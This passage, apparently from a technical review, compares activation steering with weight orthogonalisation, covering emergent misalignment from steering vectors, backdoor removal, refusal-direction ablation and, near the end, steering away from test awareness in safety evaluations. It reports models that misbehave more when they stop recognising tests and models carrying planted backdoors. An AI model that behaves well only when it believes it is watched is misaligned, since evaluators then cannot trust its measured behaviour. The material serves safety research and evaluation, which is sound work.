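| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

On a second set of requests, the steered models gave misaligned answers 15% to 62% of the time, and each again did so more often than its fine-tuned counterpart. Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports had similar effects. Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code did not produce comparable increases, so the effect depended on the content of the training.

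Cao and colleagues' comparison does not support their conclusion that steering causes more severe misalignment than fine-tuning, because they amplified the vector well beyond the average shift that fine-tuning had produced. In the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the unamplified vector produced only 0.3% misaligned answers. The rate rose to 37.4% at an intermediate strength and fell to zero at the highest. That zero reflects a collapse in the model's writing rather than better behaviour, since only 4 of 313 answers were coherent enough to count.

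The result is also weak evidence about typical steering vectors, because this vector came from comparing two models instead of two groups of examples, and one of the models had been deliberately taught something harmful. The test mostly measures whether a model stops refusing harmful requests, which is narrower than the broad change in attitudes originally described as emergent misalignment. The result does show that a vector made entirely from programming requests can change behaviour far outside programming. Anyone who extracts a vector from a fine-tuned model has to check for such changes, even if the vector seems to work as intended.

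### Does either operation disturb other behaviours less?

No study appears to have shown that addition or removal has fewer off-target effects when both change the target behaviour by the same amount. *SteeringSafety* comes nearest, since it applies both to the same models and measures what its researchers call entanglement:

entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)²)

The average includes every dataset outside the target behaviour. If results on nine datasets stay the same and the result on a tenth changes by 30 points, the entanglement is about 9.5 points, so a moderate figure can come from one large change.

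These results are also harder to compare because the interventions' effects were not matched. When the researchers dropped their limit on changes to ordinary text and chose the most effective settings, entanglement often more than doubled. Their versions of removal and addition also acted on different layers and tokens.

Steering vectors computed in different ways can also differ in their side effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, a PCA vector and a contrastive mean-difference vector both reduced hallucinations in which the model makes claims that neither its source text nor its training supports. The PCA vector also reduced hallucinations in which the model contradicts its source text, but the mean-difference vector made these worse. Applying an intervention only to prompts that resembled the target usually reduced entanglement without making the intervention less effective. This failed for bias, where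 ordinary prompts triggered the intervention too often.

Removing a refusal direction can also have different side effects in different models. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) examines how models from two families handle decision tasks after the removal. In both families, removal changed how optimistic the decisions were and reduced the language of uncertainty, but expressed confidence rose in one family and fell in the other. The original models had never refused these tasks in 10,800 attempts, so the changes cannot come from answers that they had previously withheld.

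A researcher could use the backdoored Gemma model to compare addition with removal directly. They could subtract the backdoor vector at run time, adjust its strength until attack success matched the 5.5% left by the unprotected weight edit, and count harmful answers to the same 749 requests. If subtraction raised the share of harmful answers by clearly more than 14 points, removal would have the smaller off-target effect in at least one case.

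## Other ways to turn a steering vector into a weight change

A developer may want a weight change that strengthens a behaviour, which weight orthogonalisation cannot do, or one that leaves most of the model unchanged. Some methods for this edit the same output matrices by a different rule, and others learn the change through training.

### Amplifying a direction

The simplest variation reverses the sign of the edit:

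W′ = W + a·d(dᵀW)

With a = 0.5 and d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the column (2, 1, 0) becomes (2.6, 1.8, 0), and its component along d rises from 2 to 3. Glass and colleagues used this edit to shorten the answers of five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They found d by contrasting prompts that ask for short and long answers, and chose a separate value of a for each layer because setting a = 1 in every layer produced broken text. The edit reduced the average length of the models' responses to requests for a brief summary from 107.8 tokens to 60.7.

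Glass and colleagues then trained the edited models further on ordinary data. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that a second model scores highly, left the average at 59.4 tokens. Fine-tuning on general instructions raised it to 68.6. The three Llama models kept the whole effect of the edit, but Qwen3 14B lost 71% of it and SOLAR 10.7B lost all of it. Training never restored more than 0.79% of what the edit had changed along d. The longer answers came back through changes elsewhere in the weights, so checking the edited direction would not have revealed the problem. Any stored change therefore needs a new behavioural test after later training.

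### Choosing which components to edit

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, divide the output matrices into smaller components. One component is the part of an attention block's output matrix that belongs to a single head, or the column of an MLP's output matrix that belongs to a single neuron. The method then has four steps:

1. Sort the model's own answers by whether they show the target behaviour. Compute a mean-difference vector v at the output of each attention block and each MLP, averaging over the tokens of the answers.
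2. Give each component a score, g = cos(v, Wμ), where μ is the component's average input. A positive score means that the component usually writes towards the behaviour, and a negative score means that it usually writes against it.
3. Convert the score into an edit size, λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α)). The setting ρ limits the total amount of editing, and α controls how many components stay unchanged.
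4. Edit the component to W′ = W + λ·v̂(v̂ᵀW)/‖v̂ᵀW‖, where v̂ is v scaled to length 1.

For example, if ρ is 0.5 and α is 0.6, components with scores between −0.3 and 0.3 do not change. A score of 0.9 gives an edit of 3, a score of 0.4 gives an edit of 0.5, and a score of −0.5 gives an edit of −1, which weakens a component that works against the behaviour.

Setting λ to −‖v̂ᵀW‖ in the fourth step gives W − v̂(v̂ᵀW), which is orthogonalisation. Steer2Edit therefore makes the same kind of change to a component as orthogonalisation does, but with a different size and sometimes the opposite sign. It also uses a separate direction for each block.

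Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with three steering methods. For each method, they varied the strength and plotted the target behaviour against accuracy on unrelated tests. At equal accuracy, Steer2Edit beat the best steering method by an average of 17.2% in safety, 9.8% in truthfulness and 12.2% in shortening a model's reasoning. Safety means refusing harmful requests disguised to get past the model's training. The results below are for two of the models. Accuracy is the average over tests of mathematics, programming and common sense.

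| Method | Llama 2 70B: refusals | Llama 2 70B: accuracy | Qwen2.5-VL 7B: refusals | Qwen2.5-VL 7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 51.8% | 73.9% | 76.6% |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | 74.3% | 50.4% | 85.4% | 76.0% |
| Steering, strength 1.0 | 78.9% | 48.1% | 80.3% | 62.8% |
| Steer2Edit | 97.0% | 35.7% | 98.2% | 76.0% |

Steering at 0.5 and the weight edit both lowered Qwen's accuracy by 0.6 points, so their effects on refusal can be compared directly, and the edit produced 12.8 points more refusals. The edit made Llama 2 70B refuse more than steering did at any strength, but it also lowered the model's GSM8K score from 48.3% to 26.9%. A developer who needs the model to do arithmetic might well prefer steering, despite its weaker effect.

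Steer2Edit made Llama 2 7B refuse more of the disguised harmful requests than steering did, although both methods led it to refuse safe requests at nearly the same rate. The edited model refused 88.1% of the disguised harmful requests, compared with 60.5% under steering at a strength of 0.5. On a set of safe requests that look risky, the unmodified model refused 60.1%, the edited model 66.4% and the steered model 65.8%.

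The reasoning result is weaker than it looks on average. Qwen3-4B scored only 44.4% on the GPQA science questions after the edit, although Sun and colleagues describe accuracy as preserved there. A variant of the edit that left reasoning on mathematics problems almost at its original length (6,389 tokens, down from 6,675) scored 67.5%. Shortening the reasoning seems to have lowered accuracy considerably on the hardest questions.

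Steer2Edit also had an advantage in tuning. Sun and colleagues searched a grid of its three settings for the best target score on validation data, while a steering vector has only one setting, its strength. Contrastive activation addition came close to Steer2Edit for safety in Mistral 7B, but not in the other experiments. Methods that steer only selected heads or neurons also came closer. One of them reached 77.2% refusals in Llama 2 7B with 30.2% accuracy, compared with 88.2% and 28.0% for Steer2Edit. Some of Steer2Edit's benefit may therefore come from choosing components well rather than from storing the change in the weights.

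When Sun and colleagues removed the threshold, so that every component received an edit, Llama 3 8B scored zero on all three capability tests. Orthogonalisation also edits every output matrix but does little damage, probably because it subtracts only what each component already writes along v̂. λ has no such limit, so a component that writes very little along v̂ can still get a large edit.

The examples matter as much for this edit as they do for steering. Sun and colleagues had one language model label answers as truthful or not, then repeated the experiment with labels from a second model. The two models agreed on 83.8% of the answers. With the first model's labels, the edit raised Llama 3 8B's truthfulness score from 40.3% to 53.1% and lowered its accuracy from 65.8% to 62.7%. With the second model's labels, truthfulness rose to 50.6% and accuracy did not fall.

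### Folding an input-dependent shift into the weights

Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, let the steering push vary with the activation and still store it in the weights. They train a classifier whose score for a concept includes a quadratic term:

f(x) = xᵀQx + qᵀx + k

The direction in which this score rises fastest is 2Qx + q, which depends on x. Moving the activation a distance set by α in that direction gives

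x′ = x + α(2Qx + q) = Mx + c

with M = I + 2αQ and c = αq, where I is the identity matrix. If a layer computes Wz + b, an engineer can store MW in place of W and Mb + c in place of b. The edited layer then produces exactly the steered activation, with no extra work at run time. Zhu and Khalili prove that this is as far as the approach goes, because any smooth score more complicated than a quadratic gives a shift that no matrix and bias can reproduce.

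The formula includes both main methods. Setting M = I and c = αv gives a constant steering vector stored as a bias, and setting M = I − ddᵀ and c = 0 gives directional ablation.

The method works on the output of a single attention head or MLP, but not on the residual stream itself. The stream carries earlier layers' outputs to the next layer by addition, and that path has no matrix to multiply by M, so software has to apply the shift at run time. Orthogonalisation avoids this problem by editing every matrix that writes to the stream.

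On a set of sycophancy questions, Zhu and Khalili measured how much each method changed the gap between the model's probabilities for the two answers. Subtracting the contrastive vector reduced the gap by 0.040, and the quadratic method reduced it by 0.078. When the aim was to increase sycophancy, the contrastive vector changed the gap by 0.007 and the quadratic method by 0.032. All of these effects are small, and the two methods performed about equally on corrigibility. The researchers tried the same four strengths for every method, but the same strength may not be comparable across methods.

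Zhu and Khalili did not report capability scores for the sycophancy experiment. When they steered Llama 2 7B towards refusing harmful requests, MMLU was 47.3% with the quadratic method and 47.2% with the mean difference, and GSM8K was 22.4% and 22.6% respectively. In the truthfulness experiment, the quadratic method raised the share of true answers to 41.6%, against 39.5% for the mean difference, but cross-entropy loss on ordinary text was 2.41 against 2.17. Zhu and Khalili call these losses comparable, but the gap of 0.24 is larger than the average damage from subtracting a vector in the 2024 comparison on web text, so the extra truthfulness may have come with a real loss of capability in this model. In Gemma 3 12B, the quadratic method gave both a higher share of true answers and a lower loss.

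A further test supports varying the shift between activations. When every activation received the average shift instead of its own, the share of true answers in Llama 2 7B fell to 38.6%, slightly below the result for the mean difference.

### When a weight change and an activation shift are equivalent

Most weight changes don't come from a formula like M. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, ask when shifting activations can reproduce the effect of ordinary fine-tuning. In most current models, an MLP computes

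MLP(h) = W_d m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

Here φ is a fixed nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. If fine-tuning changes W_g by a small amount ΔW_g, the product W_g h changes by (ΔW_g)h. Shifting the input by Δh changes the same product by W_g Δh. To first order (ignoring the squares of small quantities), both changes pass through the rest of the calculation in the same way. The same is true of W_u. Changing the output matrix W_d, however, adds (ΔW_d)m directly to the result. A shift after the MLP can supply that term, but a shift before it has no matching term.

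The equivalence requires small changes, and Adila and colleagues warn that it may fail for large ones, which would include strong steering. It also requires a shift that depends on the input, because (ΔW_d)m is different for every token. Adila and colleagues therefore train two small matrices at each layer to compute the shift from the current activation.

They recommend applying this shift to the output of the whole block, after the attention output, the MLP output and the earlier contents of the stream have been added together. In a Llama model, the MLP's output was 40% to 70% as large as the block's, so a shift computed from the MLP alone misses much of what fine-tuning can change. The choice makes no difference for a constant steering vector, because adding it at either point gives the same sum.

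In each of four models, the trained shifts came within 0.9 points of full fine-tuning on average across six tasks, while training at most 0.04% as many parameters. A single trained vector per layer, the same for every token, was less than 5 points behind full fine-tuning. A constant vector can therefore do much more than the mean-difference results suggest, if it is trained and applied at every layer. The experiments changed the location and the number of layers together, so they don't show how much each contributed.

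Adila and colleagues also trained weights and activation shifts together. The combination can express changes that neither can make alone, because fine-tuning an MLP cannot rescale what is already in the residual stream, and a shift after the block can act only on the sum of the stream's contents and the MLP's output. The weights and shifts tended to learn the same thing unless the researchers forced them into perpendicular directions. With that constraint, the combination was the outright best method in three of nine tests.

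Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, use the small-change approximation to derive a steering vector from a weight change. They train a LoRA adapter for a behaviour and multiply its weight change by a number s, so that s = 0 gives the original model and s = 1 the fine-tuned one. The steering vector is the rate at which an activation changes as s rises from zero, averaged over many prompts. This vector can be inaccurate because the activation may not move in a straight line as s grows, and may move differently for different prompts. Kunda and colleagues bound both errors using the second derivatives of the activation, and add a correction to the adapters that keeps those derivatives small.

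The experiments covered three styles (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language), alone and in combination, in three models. A classifier judged whether each answer showed the requested style. With the correction, the translated vectors succeeded 46.4% of the time, compared with 27.4% for contrastive activation addition. Most of that lead came from one Qwen model, where the rates were 64.7% and 24.5%. In a Gemma model, they were 32.0% and 26.2%.

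The adapters themselves, merged into the weights, succeeded 79.9% of the time. Some of this gap must come from the approximation, but the merged adapters also changed every layer, while the vectors acted at only one layer. The experiment measured only style, so it can't show which version preserved capability better.

### Subtracting two fine-tunes

A developer with a trained adapter can also skip the activations altogether. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025), Fierro and Roger make two small fine-tunes of the same model, one towards a behaviour and one towards its opposite. They subtract the second set of weights from the first and add a multiple of the difference to the model:

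w = θ⁺ − θ⁻, θ′ = θ + k·w

Subtracting the second fine-tune's weight change from the first's removes what the two share, as a contrast set does. Suppose the first fine-tune changes two weights by (3, 2) and the second changes them by (−1, 2), where the shared 2 comes from learning the format of the training answers. The difference is (4, 0), so the effect of the format cancels. The resulting edit changes many matrices at once and need not lie along any single direction in the residual stream.

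Fierro and Roger get the training answers by instructing the model to show the trait or its opposite, then leave the instruction out during training. They use simple questions from a narrow range to test how far the method generalises. Activation steering was weak on their sycophancy tests, which differed more from the training questions than those in earlier steering work. Weight steering worked better, particularly at changing the substance of an answer as well as its tone. They report that weight steering controlled behaviour on unfamiliar questions more strongly than activation steering before general capabilities declined.

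They also tested sycophancy that a model picked up during fine-tuning. In a toy version, the model learned to find greatest common divisors from examples in which the user always suggested the right answer, and was then tested on problems where the suggestion was always wrong. Weight steering again did better than activation steering. In their experiments on task-specific fine-tuning, it reduced sycophancy while keeping the gains on the task.

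Another experiment gives some reason not to overstate the advantage of weight steering. A model trained never to refuse school mathematics problems had to learn to refuse harmful requests written as such problems. Weight steering worked and activation steering on the same data did not, but the simpler method of mixing examples of refusal into the training data also generalised surprisingly well.

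Fierro and Roger acknowledge that they compared their method with only one kind of activation steering, used simple tasks, and looked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests. It is therefore unclear how much the method reduces capability. The method also needs two training runs, whereas computing a mean-difference vector needs none.

### Steering during training

The remaining method, preventative steering, tries to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait. It uses persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025 as steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. A developer adds the unwanted trait's vector while fine-tuning the model and removes it afterwards.

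Adding the bad trait during fine-tuning can keep the model from learning it. Suppose the training answers are sycophantic, and matching them requires an activation with a component of 4 along the sycophancy direction, where the model normally has −1. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights to supply the missing 5. If the steering vector already supplies it, matching the answers doesn't require the weights to change in that direction. When the developer removes the vector after training, the component returns to −1, and the developer stores an ordinary fine-tuned model.

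Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, applied the method to teaching a model new facts and looked for side effects on harmless training data. They favour it over steering after training because it preserves MMLU accuracy. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, point out that earlier checks of this advice measured only capability. They tested sycophancy and hallucination vectors in three models and also measured how the models handled harmful requests.

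The method preserved MMLU scores, which varied by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength rose from 0 to 3, but it was less successful at reducing sycophancy and hallucination. Fine-tuning on sycophantic or hallucinated answers had raised these traits to between 89% and 100%. At the highest strength, sycophancy fell to 28% in Llama 3.1 8B but only to 60% and 76% in two Qwen models, and hallucination stayed at 70% or more in all three.

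Refusals changed much more than MMLU scores did. On one test of harmful requests, using the hallucination vector during training cut the rate of harmful answers from 61% to 22% in the Llama model and from 91% to 6% in the larger Qwen model. Much of this drop may come from restoring refusals that the hallucination data had apparently weakened. The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, and their direction varied between safety tests. In the Llama model, harmful answers rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one test and fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on another. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences this small may be due to chance.

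Tang and colleagues could not say whether steering during training (preventative steering) is better than steering after training. They applied steering after training to the original models, which showed the traits only 4% to 34% of the time, so the two methods started from different levels of the traits. They also did not measure MMLU accuracy for steering after training. Their results support the claim that preventative steering preserves multiple-choice accuracy, but not that it preserves more than steering after training does.

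### Comparisons with orthogonalisation

None of these studies compares its method with weight orthogonalisation on the same behaviour. Sun and colleagues tested Steer2Edit against another weight edit, AlphaEdit, but AlphaEdit was designed to change single facts and had almost no effect on behaviour. Zhu and Khalili compared their method with constant vectors and rotations, Adila and colleagues with fine-tuning and trained shifts, and Kunda and colleagues with other forms of steering. Glass and colleagues used both orthogonalisation and amplification, but for different behaviours.

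The closest to a direct test is an informal experiment that a reader of the weight-steering work posted online, which used moral judgements instead of sycophancy. Directional ablation lowered a model's score for respect for authority, the target, by 1.94 on a log-odds scale, and its score for caring about others, which should not have changed, by 1.80. Weight steering lowered them by 0.89 and 0.49, a better ratio of intended to unintended change. But the reader had calibrated weight steering differently and expected a larger effect at the proper setting, which might also have increased the side effect.

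## Choosing a method for a given job

Before comparing steering with orthogonalisation, developers should test whether a few sentences in the prompt produce the behaviour they want, because writing a prompt requires no contrast set, no access to the model's activations and no special software.

### Prompting comes first

The best-known evidence for prompting comes from AxBench. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tried to make two Gemma 2 models work each one into answers to unrelated instructions. They prepared 72 texts with each concept and 72 without it, from which the other methods learned. For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept. The Gemma models then answered ten instructions per concept in at most 128 tokens, and the steering methods had 14 strengths to choose from. These are the average scores, out of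 2:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a small trained change to activations | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one trained direction | 0.543 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.239 |
| PCA vector | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 |

Wu and colleagues class LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it changes activations, so the ranking doesn't show that changing weights works better. Training seems to matter more than whether a method changes weights or activations. Prompting also gained most from a larger model. Its score rose from about 0.71 with 2 billion parameters to 1.07 with 9 billion, while the score for mean-difference steering stayed between 0.16 and 0.32.

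AxBench may be unfair to the mean difference. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts that contained each concept, while the Gemma model wrote the texts without it, in reply to different instructions. The mean difference therefore includes a difference in writing style. The centred vectors of Xenos and colleagues, which would cancel a style shared by all the concept texts, scored 0.565, though on only ten concepts. AxBench also tests only adding a concept, so it gives no evidence about directional ablation or orthogonalisation.

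Better vectors have not clearly changed the ranking. Alex Turner, who helped develop activation addition, later led a Google DeepMind group that found vectors by optimisation instead of averaging. In a Gemini 1.5 model, these vectors no longer beat prompting at raising TruthfulQA scores. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the methods that beat the prompt also caused more side effects.

Supporters of steering reply that these comparisons use cooperative models. A model with a planted backdoor may behave badly regardless of its prompt, and someone who downloads a model can delete the prompt. Adding an instruction to a safety test can also change the situation under study. The choice between steering and orthogonalisation matters mainly in cases like these, and where a developer needs finer control than prompting allows.

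### How the two methods differ in use

The table compares the usual form of each method.

| | Activation addition at run time | Weight orthogonalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening a behaviour | Yes | No |
| Graded strength | Any value, for each request | Partial edit, fixed when the file is saved |
| Switching off | Stop adding the vector | Load the original weights |
| Only some inputs | Yes, with a detector | No, but it removes only what is present |
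| Extra work per token | One addition at each steered layer | None |
| Serving software | Must support steering | Any that runs the model |
| File to distribute | About half a megabyte, plus the model | The whole edited model |
| Mixture-of-experts models | One addition, whichever experts are active | Every expert's output matrix |
| Quantised models | Works on an existing quantised copy | Best done before quantising |
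| Can a recipient undo it? | Yes, by not loading the vector | Not from a fully edited file alone |

Some of the entries for orthogonalisation depend on how the developer distributes the edit. The edit is a rank-one change to each matrix, so a developer can also distribute it as a LoRA adapter containing r̂ and the row r̂ᵀW for each matrix. For Llama 3 8B, the adapter contains about a million numbers, or 2 megabytes at 16 bits each, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model. Software that supports adapters can then switch the edit on and off or apply it at partial strength. Some of this software does not accept an adapter for the embedding matrix, and without one, the embedding's component along r̂ stays in the residual stream.

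Both operations add very little computation at run time. Even run-time ablation after every block of Llama 3 8B takes only about a million arithmetic operations per token, while the model itself needs about 16 billion. An intervention can still slow a server down, because fast inference programs often merge several steps into one and may have to separate them if the intervention falls between them.

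Quantisation can partly undo an orthogonalised edit. In the earlier example, editing the column (2, 1, 0) gave (0.8, −0.6, 0), which has no component along r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the quantised format stores only multiples of 0.5, the column becomes (1, −0.5, 0), which has a component of 0.2 along r̂. These rounding errors are unlikely to restore the behaviour, because they mostly point in different directions for different columns. The developer should still repeat the behavioural tests on the quantised file. An adapter can avoid the problem if the developer computes its rows from the quantised matrices, because it then subtracts exactly what those matrices write along r̂.

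### Steering only some inputs

Conditional steering adds the vector only when a detector judges that a prompt needs it:

h′ = h + αv if c·p > θ, otherwise h′ = h

Here p is the activation at the end of the prompt, c is a direction that separates prompts that need the change from those that don't, and θ is a threshold. The developer can find c from a second contrast set containing both kinds of prompt.

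The benefit of conditional steering depends on the detector's error rates. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests need steering, and the detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The software then steers 95 requests that need it and 198 that don't, while the other 9,702 ordinary requests avoid any side effects. The five missed requests may matter more if the behaviour is dangerous. In *SteeringSafety*, false alarms spoiled conditional steering for bias, though the method usually helped with other behaviours.

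Matrix edits cannot include a threshold like this, but a change that applies to every input can still affect behaviour on only some of them. *Interim Research Report Mechanisms of Awareness* describes a steering vector that was enough to reproduce a simple backdoor affecting how risky a model's choices were. Later layers combine the vector with the rest of the activation, so the same vector can change the answer to one prompt and not to another. Testing a constant vector on a few typical prompts therefore cannot rule out rare effects.

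### Who can see the change

Anyone with both the original and the orthogonalised weights can recover the direction by subtracting one set from the other. With only the edited weights, an auditor can look for a direction that no output matrix writes to, by computing

M = Σ WWᵀ

over all the output matrices. For any unit direction d, the number dᵀMd is the total squared size of what the matrices write along d. Full orthogonalisation makes it zero for r̂. An exact zero could also come from the model's design, and it would not reveal what behaviour the developer had removed. A partial edit or a protected edit like NEEDLE may leave no such trace.

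People who use a model through a company's servers can't make these checks or see a steering vector. Willison (2026) quotes the first version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, which described safeguards that would make the model less effective when asked to help develop frontier language models, without telling the user. The safeguards would use "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". According to Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic reversed this within 48 hours after a strongly negative reaction, and flagged requests now go visibly to an older model. Users can't tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake when steering is hidden, so a company that steers a public model should say so.

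### Case 1: a style that each user can adjust

Suppose a company wants to give each user a slider for how formal or detailed an assistant's answers are. The choice is between a written instruction and a steering vector. Orthogonalisation is a poor fit because it can't strengthen a style and would need a separate file or adapter for each setting.

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) compared steering vectors with written instructions in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, using four models with up to 9 billion parameters. They made the vectors from pairs of requests with and without an instruction such as "answer in lowercase". When the prompt contained no instruction, the models met the format requirements about 10% of the time, often by accident, and steering raised this to about 30%. Written instructions alone worked more than half the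 time in every model. Adding the vector to a written instruction gave a statistically significant improvement in only one of the four models. For formats like these, a written instruction is much more effective than a vector, which is at best a supplement.

The method Stolfo and colleagues use to set the steering strength would suit a slider. Like the adjustable ablation of Marshall and colleagues, it gives every activation the same component along the direction. Stolfo and colleagues set this component to its average when the instruction is present, but a slider could set it anywhere between the averages with and without the instruction. For answer length, which varies continuously, they tried different fixed strengths instead.

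Servers with many users often save the activations for a shared system prompt and reuse them for everyone. If the vector acts on those tokens, the saved activations are correct for only one slider setting. Steering only the tokens after the shared prompt avoids the problem. The server also has to support a different strength for each request, which some software has lacked.

The company should start with a few written style instructions. If users need finer adjustments than instructions allow, or the style fades during long answers, it should add run-time steering and limit its strength. It should choose that limit by testing answers as long as those users will request.

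### Case 2: a planted behaviour in weights about to be released

If a developer has found a backdoor, knows its trigger and plans to publish the model's weights, the repair has to be in the weights themselves. A system prompt or a separate control vector would protect only the people who chose to use it, and an attacker could leave it out.

If the developer has a clean copy from before the backdoor was planted, the safest repair is to retrain from that copy without the bad examples, because this doesn't depend on finding the right direction. If there is no such copy, or retraining costs too much, a weight edit is a good choice. The edit should protect the model's refusals, as NEEDLE does.

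A backdoor can still be dangerous even if it rarely works after the edit. At the 5% average success rate that NEEDLE left in Qwen, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 independent attempts. Fine-tuning with the trigger inserted removed some backdoors more completely, so the developer should try it too, perhaps in combination with the edit.

The developer should make the edit before quantising the model, and should apply it to every expert if the model is a mixture of experts. The developer then needs to test the exact file that will be published, including with variants of the trigger. They should also fine-tune the edited model on ordinary data and try the trigger again, because people who download open weights often train them further, and such training undid one of the edits by Glass and colleagues. If the developer doesn't know the trigger,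 neither steering nor orthogonalisation directly solves the problem.

### Case 3: a temporary change to test a model

Language models often recognise that they are in a safety test, and a model that behaves well for that reason might behave worse in ordinary use. Evaluators therefore want to see how it behaves when it doesn't recognise the test. Telling the model that the situation is real changes the test and may itself look like a trick. Evaluators can instead steer against the model's internal representation of being tested, which doesn't change the prompt.

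Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, tested steering on a model whose deployment behaviour they already knew. They had trained it to write type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in evaluations than in deployment. Steering made it behave during evaluations as it did in deployment. They had made the steering vector from the original model, before this training, so the vector could not have encoded the type-hint habit.

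Anthropic has used the method on several of its own models. For the 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, its researchers subtracted 14 vectors, one at a time, at every token. Four came from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as one stating that the assistant was being tested and one stating that it was having a conversation. The other ten came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into more interpretable features. On 100 scenarios that tempted the model to do something wrong, the unsteered model mentioned being tested over 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Subtracting any of the vectors made it mention testing less often. Subtracting some of them also led it to misbehave, in at most 8% to 9% of the scenarios, compared with about 11% for the older Claude Sonnet 4 without steering.

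Ten random features of the same size as the chosen ones produced no misbehaviour, which suggests that the effect did not come simply from disturbing the model. But the random features were not a matched control for the prompt-pair vectors, which had different lengths. The researchers also left out garbled answers and acknowledge that steering may have weakened the model's reasoning in the rest. On a test involving financial crimes, the model never misbehaved with any of the vectors.

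Anthropic subtracted test-awareness vectors at every layer of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The strength was a tenth of the average activation length in the middle layer, about the highest that didn't produce noticeable numbers of broken answers. For comparison, the researchers made control vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. Only one of the four test-awareness vectors clearly increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Sycophancy and blackmail stayed close to zero. Scores on two sets of biology questions did not change significantly, but the questions were multiple-choice, so damage to longer answers could have gone undetected.

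A separate tool that describes activations in words suggested that the steered model still often recognised the blackmail test without mentioning it. Anthropic gives two explanations for the increase in misuse, and the experiment's results fit both. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or wondering whether a request is a test may help it spot misuse, in which case steering would remove a safeguard that also works in real use.

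In 2026, Anthropic repeated the method on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with three new vectors. All three moderately increased misaligned behaviour, again mostly cooperation with misuse, but the rate stayed below that of unsteered Opus 4.6.

*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered three open models towards and away from test awareness, and found that the size and direction of the effect depended on the model and the task. When a team at the UK AI Security Institute tried Anthropic's method on the open model GLM-5, unrelated control vectors changed its behaviour in the blackmail test as much as the test-awareness vectors did, according to the news site gentic.news. That change therefore can't be attributed to reduced awareness.

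Evaluators need many control vectors because a test-awareness vector that was no different from the controls would still have the largest effect by chance one time in k + 1, where k is the number of controls. That chance is 25% with three controls and 5% with 19. Trying several awareness vectors and reporting the strongest makes a false positive more likely.

In its section on the model's internals, Anthropic's more recent *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 uses a tool that reads activations instead and translates them into sentences. In one long emotional-support conversation, the tool's output described a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. Reading activations doesn't disturb the model, but it can't show whether recognising a graded exercise changed what the model did. Steering can help answer that question, so the two methods work best together.

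For this job, run-time steering is the better choice because evaluators can try many vectors and strengths without copying the model each time. Run-time ablation is also worth trying because it is less prone to overshooting. With either method, evaluators should match the controls in size and include written tasks in the capability checks. They should report the results alongside those of the unsteered model, since that is the one people will use.
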